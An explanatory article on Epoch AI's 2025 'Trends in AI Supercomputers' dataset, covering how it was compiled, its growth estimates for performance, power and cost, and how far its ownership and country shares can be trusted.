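# "Trends in AI Supercomputers": the 2025 dataset, its methods and its forecasts

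## How the dataset was built from public reports

An AI supercomputer is a large group of specialized chips at one site, linked so that they can work together on a single job such as training a language model. Companies, governments and universities own such machines, but no public register lists them. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, released in April 2025, Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim tried to compile one for 2019 to 2025. They measured how fast the machines had grown in computing performance, power demand and hardware cost, estimated who owned them and where they were located, and extended the trends to 2030. Pilz was at Georgetown University, Sanders and Rahman were at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI development, and Heim worked with Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). A version of the paper also appeared at a workshop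 on technical AI governance at ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference.

Forecasters want such data because computing power is one of the main inputs to AI. Developers have been increasing the computation in their largest training runs by a factor of four to five a year, and someone has to pay for and power the machines that do it. Epoch AI (2026), in a report on its own work, describes large data center construction as an early sign of how fast the capacity to develop AI is growing and where that growth may hit limits.

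### Units of measurement

The standard measure of a machine's speed is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations it can perform in a second. "Trends in AI Supercomputers" multiplies the peak rate that a manufacturer advertises for one chip by the number of chips. The result is an upper limit, and slow connections between chips or immature software can keep a machine well below it. For example, the paper notes that AMD's MI300X chip has a higher theoretical performance than NVIDIA's H100, but the research firm SemiAnalysis judged it less useful for large training runs.

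The peak rate also depends on precision, meaning the number of bits that store each number. Shorter numbers take less space and less work, just as $15 billion is easier to write than $15,228,349,053.84. Chips therefore run faster on 16-bit numbers than on 32-bit ones, and many run faster still on 8-bit ones. Developers mostly trained AI models in 32-bit formats until the 2010s, moved to 16-bit late in that decade, and by 2025 seemed to be moving to 8-bit. "Trends in AI Supercomputers" measures trends using 16-bit performance, which 92% of the machines it analyzes support. Using each machine's best rating at any precision would have made some systems from the early 2020s look more powerful than they were in practice, because few developers then trained in 8-bit. The paper does use the best rating to decide whether a machine was big enough to include.

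A more intuitive unit is the H100-equivalent, which is a machine's performance divided by that of a single H100. The result also depends on numerical precision. Epoch AI rates Frontier, a supercomputer with 37,632 AMD chips at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, at 7,283 H100-equivalents. It calculates this by dividing Frontier's best performance, which is the same as its 16-bit performance, by the H100's 8-bit performance. The H100 is half as fast at 16 bits, so using 16-bit performance for both would roughly double the number. Epoch AI advises users to treat the unit as a rough guide to size, reasonable for machines built since about 2021 and less so for older ones.

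### Why existing lists were not enough

The Top500, which has ranked large computers since 1993, is a limited source for AI supercomputers because participation is voluntary. The cloud companies that own many of the largest ones have little reason to take part, since running the benchmark ties up expensive hardware and engineers, and publishing the result gives information to competitors. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, presumably to attract less scrutiny and avoid American sanctions.

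Even with full participation, the Top500 would be a poor ranking of AI supercomputers. Its benchmark, LINPACK, measures how fast a computer solves systems of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, a far higher precision than AI work needs. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku score about the same on LINPACK, at 5.6×10<sup>17</sup> and 4.4×10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. But Fugaku has no GPUs or other chips designed for low-precision arithmetic, and Eagle is nearly seven times as fast at 8-bit precision.

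Firms such as SemiAnalysis, The Information and Omdia track AI hardware commercially. Their data are for paying subscribers and usually come without a published method, so an outsider cannot easily use them to check a growth rate. They are also meant more for business intelligence than for studying long-run trends.

### The definition

A machine must meet three conditions to enter the dataset. It must contain chips suited to AI work, such as NVIDIA's V100, A100 and H100 or Google's TPUs. On the day it started operating, its theoretical performance must have been at least 1% of that of the largest known machine. Its chips must be on one contiguous campus.

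The 1% threshold rises whenever a new system sets the record. In March 2025, when xAI's Colossus held the record with 200,000 chips, a new system needed about 2,000 H100-equivalents to qualify. Until August 2024, fewer than 1,000 had been enough. For systems outside the main study period, Epoch AI later replaced the moving threshold with fixed ones of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s before 2017 and 1,000 H100s after 2024. The later version of the dataset can therefore include systems from early 2025 that the original rule would have excluded.

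The campus rule was a compromise, and "Trends in AI Supercomputers" considers three alternatives. The first was to count only chips in a single building, but some operators connect neighboring buildings with fast links and use them as one machine. The second was to use a fixed radius of, say, two or five miles, which would have required exact locations that were unavailable for most systems. The third was to ignore distance and count any system capable of training a large model. This is closest to what forecasters care about, but applying it requires details of network design and the links between sites, which public reports almost never include.

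Counting by campus has its own drawbacks. Reports seldom say where a facility ends, and this was especially hard to establish for companies and for Chinese systems. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also trained large models on chips spread over several campuses, and the dataset would list each campus as a separate machine. The definition also includes systems whose internal networks may be too weak for efficient large-scale training. The paper counts them because an owner can upgrade the network later, usually for about 10–20% of the machine's total cost.

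### Searching and checking

Most candidates came from an automated search. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supercomputers*, the dataset's original web page, outline the procedure, which ran as follows:

1. A program sent nine search terms to Google for each consecutive 12-day window from January 2019 to March 2025. It kept 30 results for "AI Supercomputer", 20 for "GPU Cluster", 10 for "H100 Cluster" and so on, up to 160 per window. The short windows kept recent news from crowding out older announcements. Separate searches went country by country and year by year.
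2. The searches turned up over 20,000 distinct web pages. Software extracted the text, and GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, listed any AI supercomputers that each page mentioned, with the owner and the number and type of chips where the page gave them.
3. After merging duplicates, the team had about 2,500 possible machines. It used Perplexity, an AI search service, to gather more sources on each.
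4. People then checked the candidates by hand and added those that met the definition.
5. For over 500 entries an Epoch AI staff member did a second check. These were machines that were especially large for their time, most of the Chinese systems, and any outliers.

GPT-4o screened the search results before a manual check. The check had a good chance of catching any machine GPT-4o invented, but a machine it overlooked would go unnoticed unless another page or list mentioned it. The search terms were in English, and three of them named NVIDIA chips. "Trends in AI Supercomputers" acknowledges that this may have slightly raised its coverage of those chips.

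Other sources filled some of the gaps. The project had begun with Google Alerts for "AI supercomputer", which ran from June 2023 to August 2024, and two Chinese-language analysts later searched for systems in mainland China and Hong Kong. The team also used Epoch AI's dataset of notable AI models, MLPerf benchmark results, a GPU rental marketplace, published compilations of Chinese systems, and newsletters. It ran a reduced search for 2016 to 2018 to identify which machines were already in the world's top ten at the start of 2019.

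The Top500 was still useful as a source of raw facts. It usually doesn't give the number of AI chips in a system, but it gives the type of accelerator and the total number of accelerator cores. Dividing that total by the number of cores per chip gives the chip count. For example, a machine with 432,000 accelerator cores and 108 cores per chip would contain 4,000 chips. "Trends in AI Supercomputers" tested this method on systems with known chip counts and covered every edition of the list from June 2014 to November 2024.

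### What a record contains

Each entry describes one machine at one point in time, normally the date when it began operating. Frontier's entry gives May 30, 2022. Frontier was then the second most powerful machine in the dataset, with 92% of the performance of the cluster Microsoft had built for GPT-4, so it passed the 1% test. The entry quotes a source on the machine's design and shows how the chip count was calculated from 9,408 nodes with four GPUs each.

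Few owners publish that much. Amazon's cloud division spoke of "more than 4,000" A100 chips in its clusters, and another cloud provider, Vultr, of "thousands" of MI300X chips. In such cases the authors made an estimate and explained it in a note. Three fields tell a user how far to trust an entry:

- **Status** separates machines in operation from planned and decommissioned ones. "Existing" means that over 80% of the chips are believed to be available for use.
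- **Certainty** is a judgment of how likely the machine is to exist roughly as described. "Confirmed" and "Likely" are the grades good enough for analysis.
- **Single cluster** is "Yes" when the source clearly implies one connected system on one campus. Otherwise it is "No" or "Unclear".

According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), an upgrade to an existing supercomputer gets a new entry if it raises performance by more than 20% or replaces most of the chips. The dataset links the old and new entries, which lets analysts avoid counting the same hardware twice.

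Start dates in the dataset are approximate. Owners rarely announce when a machine becomes usable, so "Trends in AI Supercomputers" generally uses the date of the first report that the machine existed. According to the paper, most of these dates are probably a few weeks to a few months late, although an owner can also announce a machine before it is ready. A constant delay would shift a trend line sideways without changing its slope, but a delay that grew or shrank over the years would bias the growth rate, and the dataset provides no way to measure that.

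### Chinese systems

The public file hides the names of systems in China and Hong Kong, omits source links, and rounds numbers to one significant figure. The authors also withheld their method for finding these systems. They feared that publicity would destroy the evidence, because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had since been censored or replaced with malware. Epoch AI says it may give trusted researchers access to the full data on request.

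Rounded values and missing source links make the Chinese entries nearly impossible for outsiders to verify. Rounding alone can change a value by up to a third, since a cluster of 14,900 chips becomes 10,000 and one of 15,000 becomes 20,000. Many of these errors cancel out in a national total, but the missing sources are a more serious obstacle. In one version of Epoch AI's processed file, only 286 of 482 records link to a source. Most of the other 196 are presumably Chinese, since "Trends in AI Supercomputers" says that links were removed from the Chinese records. Readers can trace Frontier's chip count to a published sentence, but they have to take the Chinese figures, and any comparison that depends on them, largely on trust.

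### From 825 entries to 470

The full dataset behind "Trends in AI Supercomputers" had 825 entries, including rumors, plans and probable duplicates. The paper's analysis excludes 355 of these entries.

| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---:|---:|
| (full dataset) | | 825 |
| Marked "Exclude" | 99 | 726 |
| Possible duplicate | 92 | 634 |
| Not clearly a single cluster | 36 | 598 |
| Certainty below "Likely" | 15 | 583 |
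| Planned, not yet operating in March 2025 | 113 | 470 |

Of the 99 entries marked "Exclude", 85 fell short of the performance threshold. The team excluded the other 14 for various reasons, such as deciding that a system's chips did not qualify as AI chips. According to the paper, the team flagged an entry as a possible duplicate when they saw a greater than 25% chance that it described a machine already in the dataset, but Epoch AI's field definitions put the threshold at 20%. The paper's counts of unclear clusters also differ slightly. The filter removes 36, but the discussion of the campus rule lists 20 entries marked "Unclear" and eight marked "No", a total of 28. Neither discrepancy matters much for the results.

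The paper's round figure of 500 machines does not exactly match any of these totals. The shares by country and by type of owner are based on the 470 remaining entries, and older versions of a machine drop out once an upgrade replaces them. Of the 470, 389 began operating in 2019 or later. The growth rates are based on only the 57 machines that ranked among the world's ten most powerful known systems, by 16-bit performance, when they started operating between January 2019 and March 2025. An error in one of those 57 entries therefore affects the headline trends far more than an error in one of the other 413.

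### Renaming and deprecation

The dataset's web page was still titled "AI Supercomputers" on July 23, 2025. By September 6, Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *GPU Clusters*, were presenting the data under a broader name, because many of the machines do work unrelated to AI and some lack the networking that the most demanding AI jobs require. The new name suits the inclusion rule, which had always been based on the chips a machine contained, regardless of how its owner used them.

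The last update listed in *AI data centers*, Epoch AI's overview of its research on computing infrastructure, dates from March 13, 2026. Epoch AI has since marked the dataset as deprecated. It remains available, but Epoch AI now directs readers to a newer database that relies on satellite images and permits. The deprecation notice is undated but most likely went up in the spring or summer of 2026, about a year after the dataset's release. It was up by August 2026, and an earlier wording in Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* uses the name "Frontier Data Centers" for the newer database, a name that Epoch AI seems to have dropped around the middle of the year.

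## Growth in performance, power and cost of the leading systems

The dataset's best-known result is that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025. Pilz and colleagues calculated this rate, and the corresponding rates for chips, power and cost, from the 57 machines that ranked in the world's top ten when they started operating.

"Trends in AI Supercomputers" uses regression to estimate how fast performance grew. Each machine is a point on a chart, with its start date on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of its performance on the vertical axis, so steady percentage growth makes a straight line. If the best-fitting line is log<sub>10</sub>(performance) = a + b × year, performance grows by a factor of 10<sup>b</sup> a year. The measured growth factor of 2.54 a year corresponds to a slope b of 0.405. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ ln 2.54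 = 0.74 years, or about nine months.

| Quantity | Growth per year (16-bit) | 90% interval | Doubling time | Growth per year (best precision) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Performance | 2.5× | 2.4–2.7 | 9 months | 2.55× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 1.5–1.8 | 18 months | 1.46× |
| Performance per chip | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7 | 18 months | 1.77× |
| Power | 2.0× | 1.6–2.2 | 12 months | 1.78× |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× | 1.8–2.1 | 13 months | 1.76× |
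| Performance per watt | 1.34× | 1.25–1.43 | 28 months | 1.51× |
| Performance per dollar | 1.36× | 1.29–1.42 | 27 months | 1.51× |

The paper gives two different intervals for growth in power: 1.6–2.2 beside its chart of power, and 1.77–2.15 with a central value of 1.95 in its summary of all the trends. All the paper's intervals reflect how widely the points scatter around the trend line. They do not allow for errors that many points share, such as missing machines or a wrong assumption about prices.

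### More chips, and better ones

A system's performance is its number of chips times the performance of each chip, so the growth rates of the two multiply. Both rates were 1.60, and their product, 2.56, matches the measured 2.54 apart from rounding. More chips and better chips therefore contributed about equally to the growth in performance.

The chips in leading systems improved in steps as owners moved from one NVIDIA generation to the next. The V100 made up over 90% of installed performance between 2019 and 2021. The A100 had become the most common chip by 2023, and the H100 made up more than half of the total by July 2024. An H100 is about eight times as fast as a V100 at 16-bit precision. AI chips in general improved more slowly, by about 1.38× a year at the same precision. Pilz and colleagues think the leading systems exceeded that rate because their owners buy the best chips available.

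Most of the growth in power and cost also came from using more chips. Dividing either annual growth rate by 1.6, the rate for chip numbers, leaves about 1.2, so power and cost per chip, including a share of the surrounding equipment, each rose roughly 20% a year.

The 2.5× growth rate applies to the largest individual machines, not the world's total stock of AI chips. The computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter has also grown at about that rate since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

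### The effect of choosing 16-bit precision

The last column of the table shows the same trends using each machine's fastest rate at 32, 16 or 8 bits. Overall performance grows equally fast, but by this measure better chips contribute more to the growth than additional chips do. This is expected, since many newer chips run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 and older ones gain nothing.

Ranking machines by performance at their best precision also lowers the growth rates of power and cost. Neither depends on precision, but the new ranking puts a different set of 59 machines in the top ten over the years. Frontier, for example, started just behind Microsoft's GPT-4 cluster at best precision, but had nearly twice the cluster's performance at 16 bits. The finding that power doubles every year is thus less robust than the nine-month doubling of performance. At best precision, power takes about 14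 months to double.

Pilz and colleagues preferred 16 bits partly because few developers trained at 8 bits in the early 2020s. They also did not want to predict that developers will keep moving to shorter numbers, as extending a trend that includes the move from 16 to 8 bits would imply.

### Estimating power

Most owners do not say how much power their machines need, so the authors estimated it from the chips:

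power = TDP per chip × number of chips × system overhead × PUE

TDP, or thermal design power, is the maximum sustained power for which the manufacturer rates a chip. The overhead factor of 2.03 adds the power used by processors, network switches, storage and other computing equipment. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the total power of the site divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. It adds the power used for cooling and lost in power conversion.

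Take xAI's Colossus, whose 200,000 chips were H100s and H200s, each rated at 700 watts:

- The chips alone need 200,000 × 700 W = 140 MW.
- With the rest of the computing equipment, the total is 140 × 2.03 = 284 MW.
- With a PUE of 1.10, the whole site needs about 312 MW.

The paper rounds this to 300 MW. In its later documentation, Epoch AI replaced 2.03 with 1.82, citing the same NVIDIA server specifications, and the estimate for Colossus became 280 MW. Because the change lowers every modelled value by the same proportion, about 10%, it barely affects the growth rate.

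The PUE figures are also estimates. A 2024 report on the energy use of American data centers put the average for specialized AI facilities at 1.14 in 2023, 0.29 below the national average. Pilz and colleagues subtracted the same 0.29 from the national average in other years, which gave 1.22 for 2019 and 1.10 for 2025.

The result is peak demand, when every processor is fully busy. Average consumption is usually only a fraction of that. The paper compares Colossus's peak demand with the average use of 250,000 American households, at 1.23 kW each, so the comparison probably overstates how much electricity Colossus consumes.

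Performance per watt rose by 1.34× a year, so a fixed amount of computing needed about 25% less power each year. The authors attribute nearly all of this to better chips. For the modelled systems, though, that conclusion partly follows from the method. The overhead factor is the same for every machine and year, so the estimates cannot reflect more efficient switches or servers. Only the chips and the PUE can change, and the assumed PUE improves by less than 2% a year.

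### Estimating hardware cost

The paper uses an owner's published cost where there is one. Otherwise it uses a second formula, adapted from earlier work on the cost of training AI models:

cost = price per chip × number of chips × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

The first factor covers the server around the chips. The authors average it over three older NVIDIA chips, the P100, V100 and A100, and apply it to all systems. The second covers the network between servers, which they take to be 19% of the final hardware cost (1 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 1.23). The last is a 15% discount for large buyers. The authors use the latest prices known before each machine started operating and convert all costs to January 2025 dollars.

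The three factors multiply to 1.71. For Colossus, $7 billion divided by 200,000 chips is $35,000 per installed chip, and dividing that by 1.71 gives a chip price of about $20,000. If xAI paid $25,000 per chip, the total would be about $8.6 billion.

This total excludes the building, electricity and maintenance. Pilz and colleagues cite an industry estimate of $11.7 million per megawatt for data center construction, which would add about $3.5 billion for a 300 MW site. The cost growth they find, 1.9× a year, is lower than the 2.4× a year that an earlier study found for the total cost of training leading models. Training costs include research staff, and they rise when a developer uses the same machine for longer.

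"Trends in AI Supercomputers" gives individual cost estimates a 90% range of about a factor of three in either direction. For Colossus, the range is from a little over $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Google's chips are especially hard to price because Google does not sell them, so the paper infers a price by comparing their performance and manufacturing costs with those of similar NVIDIA chips.

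### Checking the estimates against reported figures

Only 15% of the power values come from owners, and the rest are modelled. Where both exist, Pilz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between them. This is limited evidence that the modelled values are accurate, because the machines range from about one megawatt to well over a hundred, and even a crude formula would put them in roughly the right order. The correlation also would not change if every estimate were doubled.

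Individual machines are a better test. The figures below come from a mid-2025 copy of the dataset, which Epoch AI published with a short analysis of power trends. The modelled power values in this copy use the newer overhead factor of 1.82.

| System | Reported power | Modelled power | Reported cost | Modelled cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Colossus, first phase (xAI) | 150 MW | 143 MW | – | $3.8B |
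| Frontier (US) | 40 MW | 40 MW | $0.62B | $0.97B |
| El Capitan (US) | 35 MW | 69 MW | $0.61B | $1.8B |
| Jupiter (Germany) | 18 MW | 33 MW | $0.29B | $1.1B |
| Alps, second phase (Switzerland) | 12 MW | 15 MW | $0.12B | $0.49B |
| Sierra (US) | 11.5 MW | 11.9 MW | $0.14B | $0.34B |
| ABCI 3.0 (Japan) | – | 8.6 MW | $0.24B | $0.22B |
| Isambard-AI (UK) | – | 7.6 MW | $0.28B | $0.25B |

The power formula gives values fairly close to those reported for the first phase of Colossus, Frontier and Sierra, but almost twice the reported value for El Capitan and Jupiter. Some of the disagreement may come from the reported numbers, since some owners count only the computing equipment and others count the whole site. A few "reported" values are also partly estimates, because the Top500 list gives average power during its benchmark, and "Trends in AI Supercomputers" multiplies that by 1.5 to approximate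 the peak and then by the PUE.

The cost formula is less accurate. It overestimates five of the seven machines with a reported cost, and for Jupiter and Alps the error is larger than the factor of three that should cover 90% of cases. However, all seven are public projects, and public laboratories can get unusually good prices. Oak Ridge reportedly paid close to half price for the GPUs in its Summit supercomputer. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to what xAI or Meta pays. It is also not fully independent, because the authors chose the 15% discount partly to bring their estimates closer to the reported costs.

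The shift from public to company machines could also bias the growth rate. Public machines, which have low reported costs, were more prominent among the leaders in the early years, while company machines, whose costs are modelled, dominate the later ones. If the formula overestimates costs, the trend would look too steep. But costs grew slightly faster, at 2.06× a year, among company systems alone, so the changing mix is unlikely to explain most of the increase.

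### How much the trend depends on where it starts

The regression begins in January 2019. Pilz and colleagues found several machines from 2017 and 2018 that lie well above the trend line, such as Sierra, which started in June 2018 with 17,280 V100s. Including them would probably lower the estimated growth rate. The authors left them out because they had searched those years less thoroughly and could not tell whether these machines were truly the largest until 2021 or whether the search had missed others. They also note that scientists used these early systems mainly for research other than large AI training runs.

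A simple check is to ignore the regression and follow the record holder, the most powerful known system at each date. The paper lists these:

| Date | Record holder | 16-bit FLOP/s | Chips | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| June 2019 | Summit | 3.46×10<sup>18</sup> | 28,000 | 13 MW | $200M |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight | 5.95×10<sup>18</sup> | 108,000 | – | – |
| June 2022 | Frontier | 1.44×10<sup>19</sup> | 38,000 | 40 MW | $600M |
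| June 2024 | Meta GenAI 2024a | 2.43×10<sup>19</sup> | 25,000 | 40 MW | $900M |
| March 2025 | Colossus | 1.98×10<sup>20</sup> | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7B |

From Summit to Colossus, performance grew 57-fold in five and three-quarter years, or only about 2.0× a year (calculated here from the paper's table). Growth was very uneven. The record rose sevenfold in the five years to June 2024, or less than 1.5× a year, and then eightfold in the next nine months. A footnote in the paper gives Summit's performance as 3.5×10<sup>19</sup>, but this is a misprint. It is ten times too high and contradicts the paper's statement that Colossus was over 50 times as powerful.

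If the record had grown from Summit's level by 2.5× a year instead of 2.0×, the leading machine in March 2025 would have been more than three times as powerful as Colossus.

Both rates can be correct because they measure different things. Summit entered service in 2018, so it is not among the 57 machines, and the regression line can start well below it. The line is also fitted to all the newcomers, including some far smaller than the record holder. Alps, for example, ranked tenth in September 2024 with 11% of the performance of Colossus. The 2.5× rate better describes how quickly a typical top-ten newcomer grew. It is a less reliable guide to the size of the single largest machine, because growth in that size is calculated from two endpoints and one unusual project can change the result.

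Some of the evidence for the late surge is also thin. Three clusters of 100,000 H100s each, belonging to xAI, Microsoft and Meta, appear in the dataset within two months of each other in autumn 2024. In its notes, Epoch AI describes the information on Microsoft's cluster in Arizona as almost entirely inference and rumor. The analysis includes Oracle's fourth-ranked cluster of 65,536 H200s because Oracle advertised that size, but Epoch AI acknowledges in the notes that the company may never have built it. Removing either cluster would not overturn the trend, but the narrow interval of 2.4–2.7 does not account for these doubts.

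Among traditional supercomputers, the performance of the leading machine on the Top500 list grew by 1.45× a year between 1994 and 2023, measured at 64-bit precision. The paper's comparison is with its 2.5× figure for AI supercomputers, but the Top500 figure follows a single record holder, so 2.0× is the closer match. Pilz and colleagues attribute the still considerably faster growth of AI machines to chips designed for AI and to companies that increased their spending much faster than governments did.

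### Comparison with training runs

To see whether the machines had kept up with the models, the authors estimated how powerful a computer each of the largest training runs would have needed:

required performance = total training computation ÷ (duration in seconds × 0.40)

The 0.40 is utilization, the share of a machine's theoretical peak speed that a training run achieves. At 40%, the machine's peak must be 2.5 times the speed the run achieves. When a developer had not published a run's duration, the authors estimated it from the trend for other large models.

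For example, Epoch AI's dataset cites an outside estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.15×10<sup>25</sup> operations over 90 to 100 days. At 95 days and 40% utilization, that would require a peak performance of 6.5×10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. OpenAI's cluster had a 16-bit peak of 7.8×10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. The same estimate gives a utilization of 32–36% rather than 40%, which accounts for most of the difference.

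Pilz and colleagues found that, throughout the period, the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. This calculation covers only the final training run. Companies also use their machines for earlier experiments and to serve customers, so the gap does not mean that 90% of the hardware was idle.

The tenfold margin is also somewhat overstated. Records of training runs seldom give the precision, so "Trends in AI Supercomputers" rates each machine at its best precision for this comparison. This doubles the rating of an A100 or H100 cluster even if the developer trained at 16 bits. The margin was also much smaller in at least one important case. The GPT-4 cluster was the most powerful known machine by this measure when it started, but it had only about 2.4 times the performance that GPT-4 required, or 1.2 times at 16 bits.

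The computation used in the largest training runs grew by about 4.2× a year from 2018 to 2024, faster than the performance of the machines, because the runs also became longer. The performance of the largest company systems grew by 3.0× a year at best precision, and training runs lasted 1.4 times as long each year, which together give 4.2× (3.0 × 1.4). According to Epoch AI's web page for the dataset, GPT-3's two-week training run in 2020 would take less than two hours on Colossus. However, a model that small might not use Colossus's 200,000 chips efficiently.

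The performance required by the largest training runs grew 3.4× a year, while that of the leading machines grew 3.0×. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.18), and "Trends in AI Supercomputers" concludes that the two kept pace. But the data are also compatible with a slow decline in the machines' lead over what the runs require. If the true rates were 3.4× and 3.0×, a tenfold lead would fall to less than fivefold in six years.

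## Ownership and country shares, and how much the data miss

Pilz and colleagues calculated ownership and country shares from the total 16-bit performance of the recorded machines in operation at each date. Companies' share rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in March 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. In 2025 the United States had about 75% of the recorded performance and China about 15%. The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of existing capacity, so how well these shares describe the world depends on which machines are missing.

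### Owners, locations and users

"Trends in AI Supercomputers" classifies each machine as private, public or public/private. A machine is private if a company owns it, and public if a government body or a university does. It is public/private if its owners come from both sectors, or if a government provided more than 25% of the funding for a company's project. The public/private class made up roughly 5% of the total in 2025.

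The performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7× a year (90% interval 2.5–2.9), compared with 1.9× (1.6–2.2) for the leading public machines. The p-value for the difference is 0.022, so if the two sectors had grown at the same rate, chance would produce a gap this wide about 2% of the time. Public machines were ahead at the start, but by March 2025 the largest of them, El Capitan, had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus.

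Companies pulled ahead of the public sector by buying more chips. At best precision, the number of chips in the leading company machines grew 1.83× a year, against 1.11× in the leading public ones, and the interval for the public figure (0.89–1.38) includes no growth. Performance per chip rose about equally fast in both sectors, at 1.65× and 1.75× a year.

A machine's owner is often not its user. Cloud companies rent out much of what they own, and a university can rent time on a private machine, although Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand chips is usually too expensive for academics. OpenAI used more computing power than any other AI developer at the end of 2025, by the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), yet it owns very little of the hardware. Colossus's role has changed since the paper came out, and Epoch AI now lists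 SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, as its owner and Anthropic as its user.

The country shares are based on where each supercomputer is located, but its owner may be headquartered in another country and its customers may be in a third.

### Four checks on coverage

Pilz and colleagues compared their dataset with four outside sources. The broadest comparison is with chip production. Press reports and analysts' estimates suggest that manufacturers had made 9.6 to 13.1 million AI chips by the end of 2024. The dataset accounts for about 1.2 million of them, roughly a tenth.

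Coverage varies greatly by chip type. The dataset has 830,000 of an estimated 2.5 to 4.5 million H100s and H200s, or 18–33% (the paper gives 20–37%, which does not match its own counts). It has 18% of AMD's MI300s, but under 4% of Google's TPUs and none of the roughly one million H20s, which NVIDIA designed for sale in China. NVIDIA and AMD sell to many customers and like to publicize successful projects, while Google has mostly kept its TPUs for its own data centers and has little reason to describe them. The production estimates are also rough. For example, the figure of four million TPUs is based on a report that Google made two million in 2023 and an assumption that it made as many in 2024.

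The second comparison is with the number of NVIDIA chips that large companies reportedly held at the end of 2024:

| Company | Reported holdings | In the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Meta | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
| CoreWeave | 175,000 | 57,000 | 33% |
| Microsoft | 475,000–855,000 | 118,000 | 14–25% |
| Google (without TPUs) | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
| ByteDance | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% |
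| Tencent | 230,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Amazon (AWS) | 200,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Apple | 180,000 | 0 | 0% |

Overall, the dataset covers about 15% of these chips. The paper gives CoreWeave's coverage as 23%, apparently because it divides by the company's whole fleet of 250,000 GPUs. For Amazon's cloud division, AWS, it gives 10% in the text but 0% in the table. Amazon had announced clusters of 20,000 H100s, which would be 10% of its holdings, but the dataset excludes them because Amazon did not say whether they were on a single campus. The 10% may be left over from an earlier count that included them.

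"Trends in AI Supercomputers" measures its coverage of China against an estimate of the country's total 16-bit performance from the market research firm IDC. The dataset had 10–14% of that total at the end of each year from 2020 to 2023, and 20% at the end of 2024. True coverage may be somewhat higher, because IDC's figure probably includes some hardware too small or scattered to qualify as an AI supercomputer. The rise in coverage also inflated the growth rate for 2024. China's recorded performance rose 3.5-fold that year, while IDC's total rose only 1.7-fold, so about half of the apparent growth came from finding a larger fraction of the machines.

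The last check was whether the dataset contains the machines used for the 25 largest known AI training runs. It has a plausible match for 12 of them. Three of the 12 are weak evidence of good coverage, because the machine was found only through a report on the training run itself. In three other cases, the developer had a suitable machine, but nobody had confirmed that it trained that model. The dataset has no match for OpenAI's GPT-4o or any of the three Anthropic models on the list. It has matches for about two thirds of the largest Chinese training runs.

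A match rate of about half is much higher than 10–20%, as one would expect if the largest machines attract the most publicity. This is somewhat reassuring about the growth trends, which depend on the leading systems, but less relevant to the ownership and country shares, which also depend on the many smaller machines that companies use to serve customers and seldom announce.

### When a small sample supports a share

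A dataset with 10% of all capacity can give accurate shares if it misses every group equally. If it misses some groups more than others, the error depends on the ratio between their coverage rates:

true private-to-public ratio = recorded ratio × (public coverage ÷ private coverage)

Pilz and colleagues think they cover government machines much better than company ones, but they do not estimate coverage for each sector. As an illustration, suppose that the dataset records half of public capacity and 12% of private capacity. Ignoring the mixed class, the recorded split of 80 to 15 then becomes:

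- Private capacity: 80 ÷ 0.12 = 667
- Public capacity: 15 ÷ 0.50 = 30
- Private share: 667 ÷ 697 = 96%

These invented rates imply an overall coverage of 14%, which is within the paper's range, so the true private share could be 96% without contradicting anything the paper reports. The same rates would raise the 2019 private share from 40% to 74%. Companies would then have owned most of the capacity throughout the period, and the paper would be wrong to describe a shift from mainly public to mainly private ownership.

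The direction of the change is much more certain than either level. The recorded ratio of private to public capacity rose about eightfold, from 40:60 to 80:15. For the true ratio to have stayed the same, coverage of company machines would have had to improve eightfold relative to coverage of public ones, and there is no sign that it did. Pilz and colleagues also cite Besiroglu and colleagues, who found that academic institutions' share of large machine-learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. That finding does not depend on locating supercomputers.

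"Trends in AI Supercomputers" suggests that its data may understate the shift to private ownership, since companies publish less. But if the gap in coverage were constant, the true private share would be higher than the recorded share in every year. In the illustration, the private share rises by only 22 percentage points, compared with 40 in the recorded data. The true shift could be larger than recorded if companies became more secretive over the period.

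### How far to trust the country shares

The country shares have the same problem. Including Google's missing TPUs would probably add mostly to the American total, while including the missing H20s and the chips of ByteDance and Tencent would add to the Chinese total. By the paper's estimate, an H20 has about a seventh of an H100's computing power, so one million H20s would equal roughly 140,000 H100s, more than the 110,000 H100-equivalents the dataset records for all of China.

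Pilz and colleagues trust the country shares mainly because of a comparison with IDC's figures. It suggests that the dataset covers 10–20% of Chinese capacity, about the same as their estimate for the United States. But within that range, one country's coverage could be twice the other's. If the dataset covered 10% of American capacity and 20% of Chinese capacity, a recorded American lead of 5 to 1 would really be 10 to 1. With the rates reversed, it would be 2.5 to 1. The United States leads in both cases, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. Pilz and colleagues found no comparable national totals for other countries.

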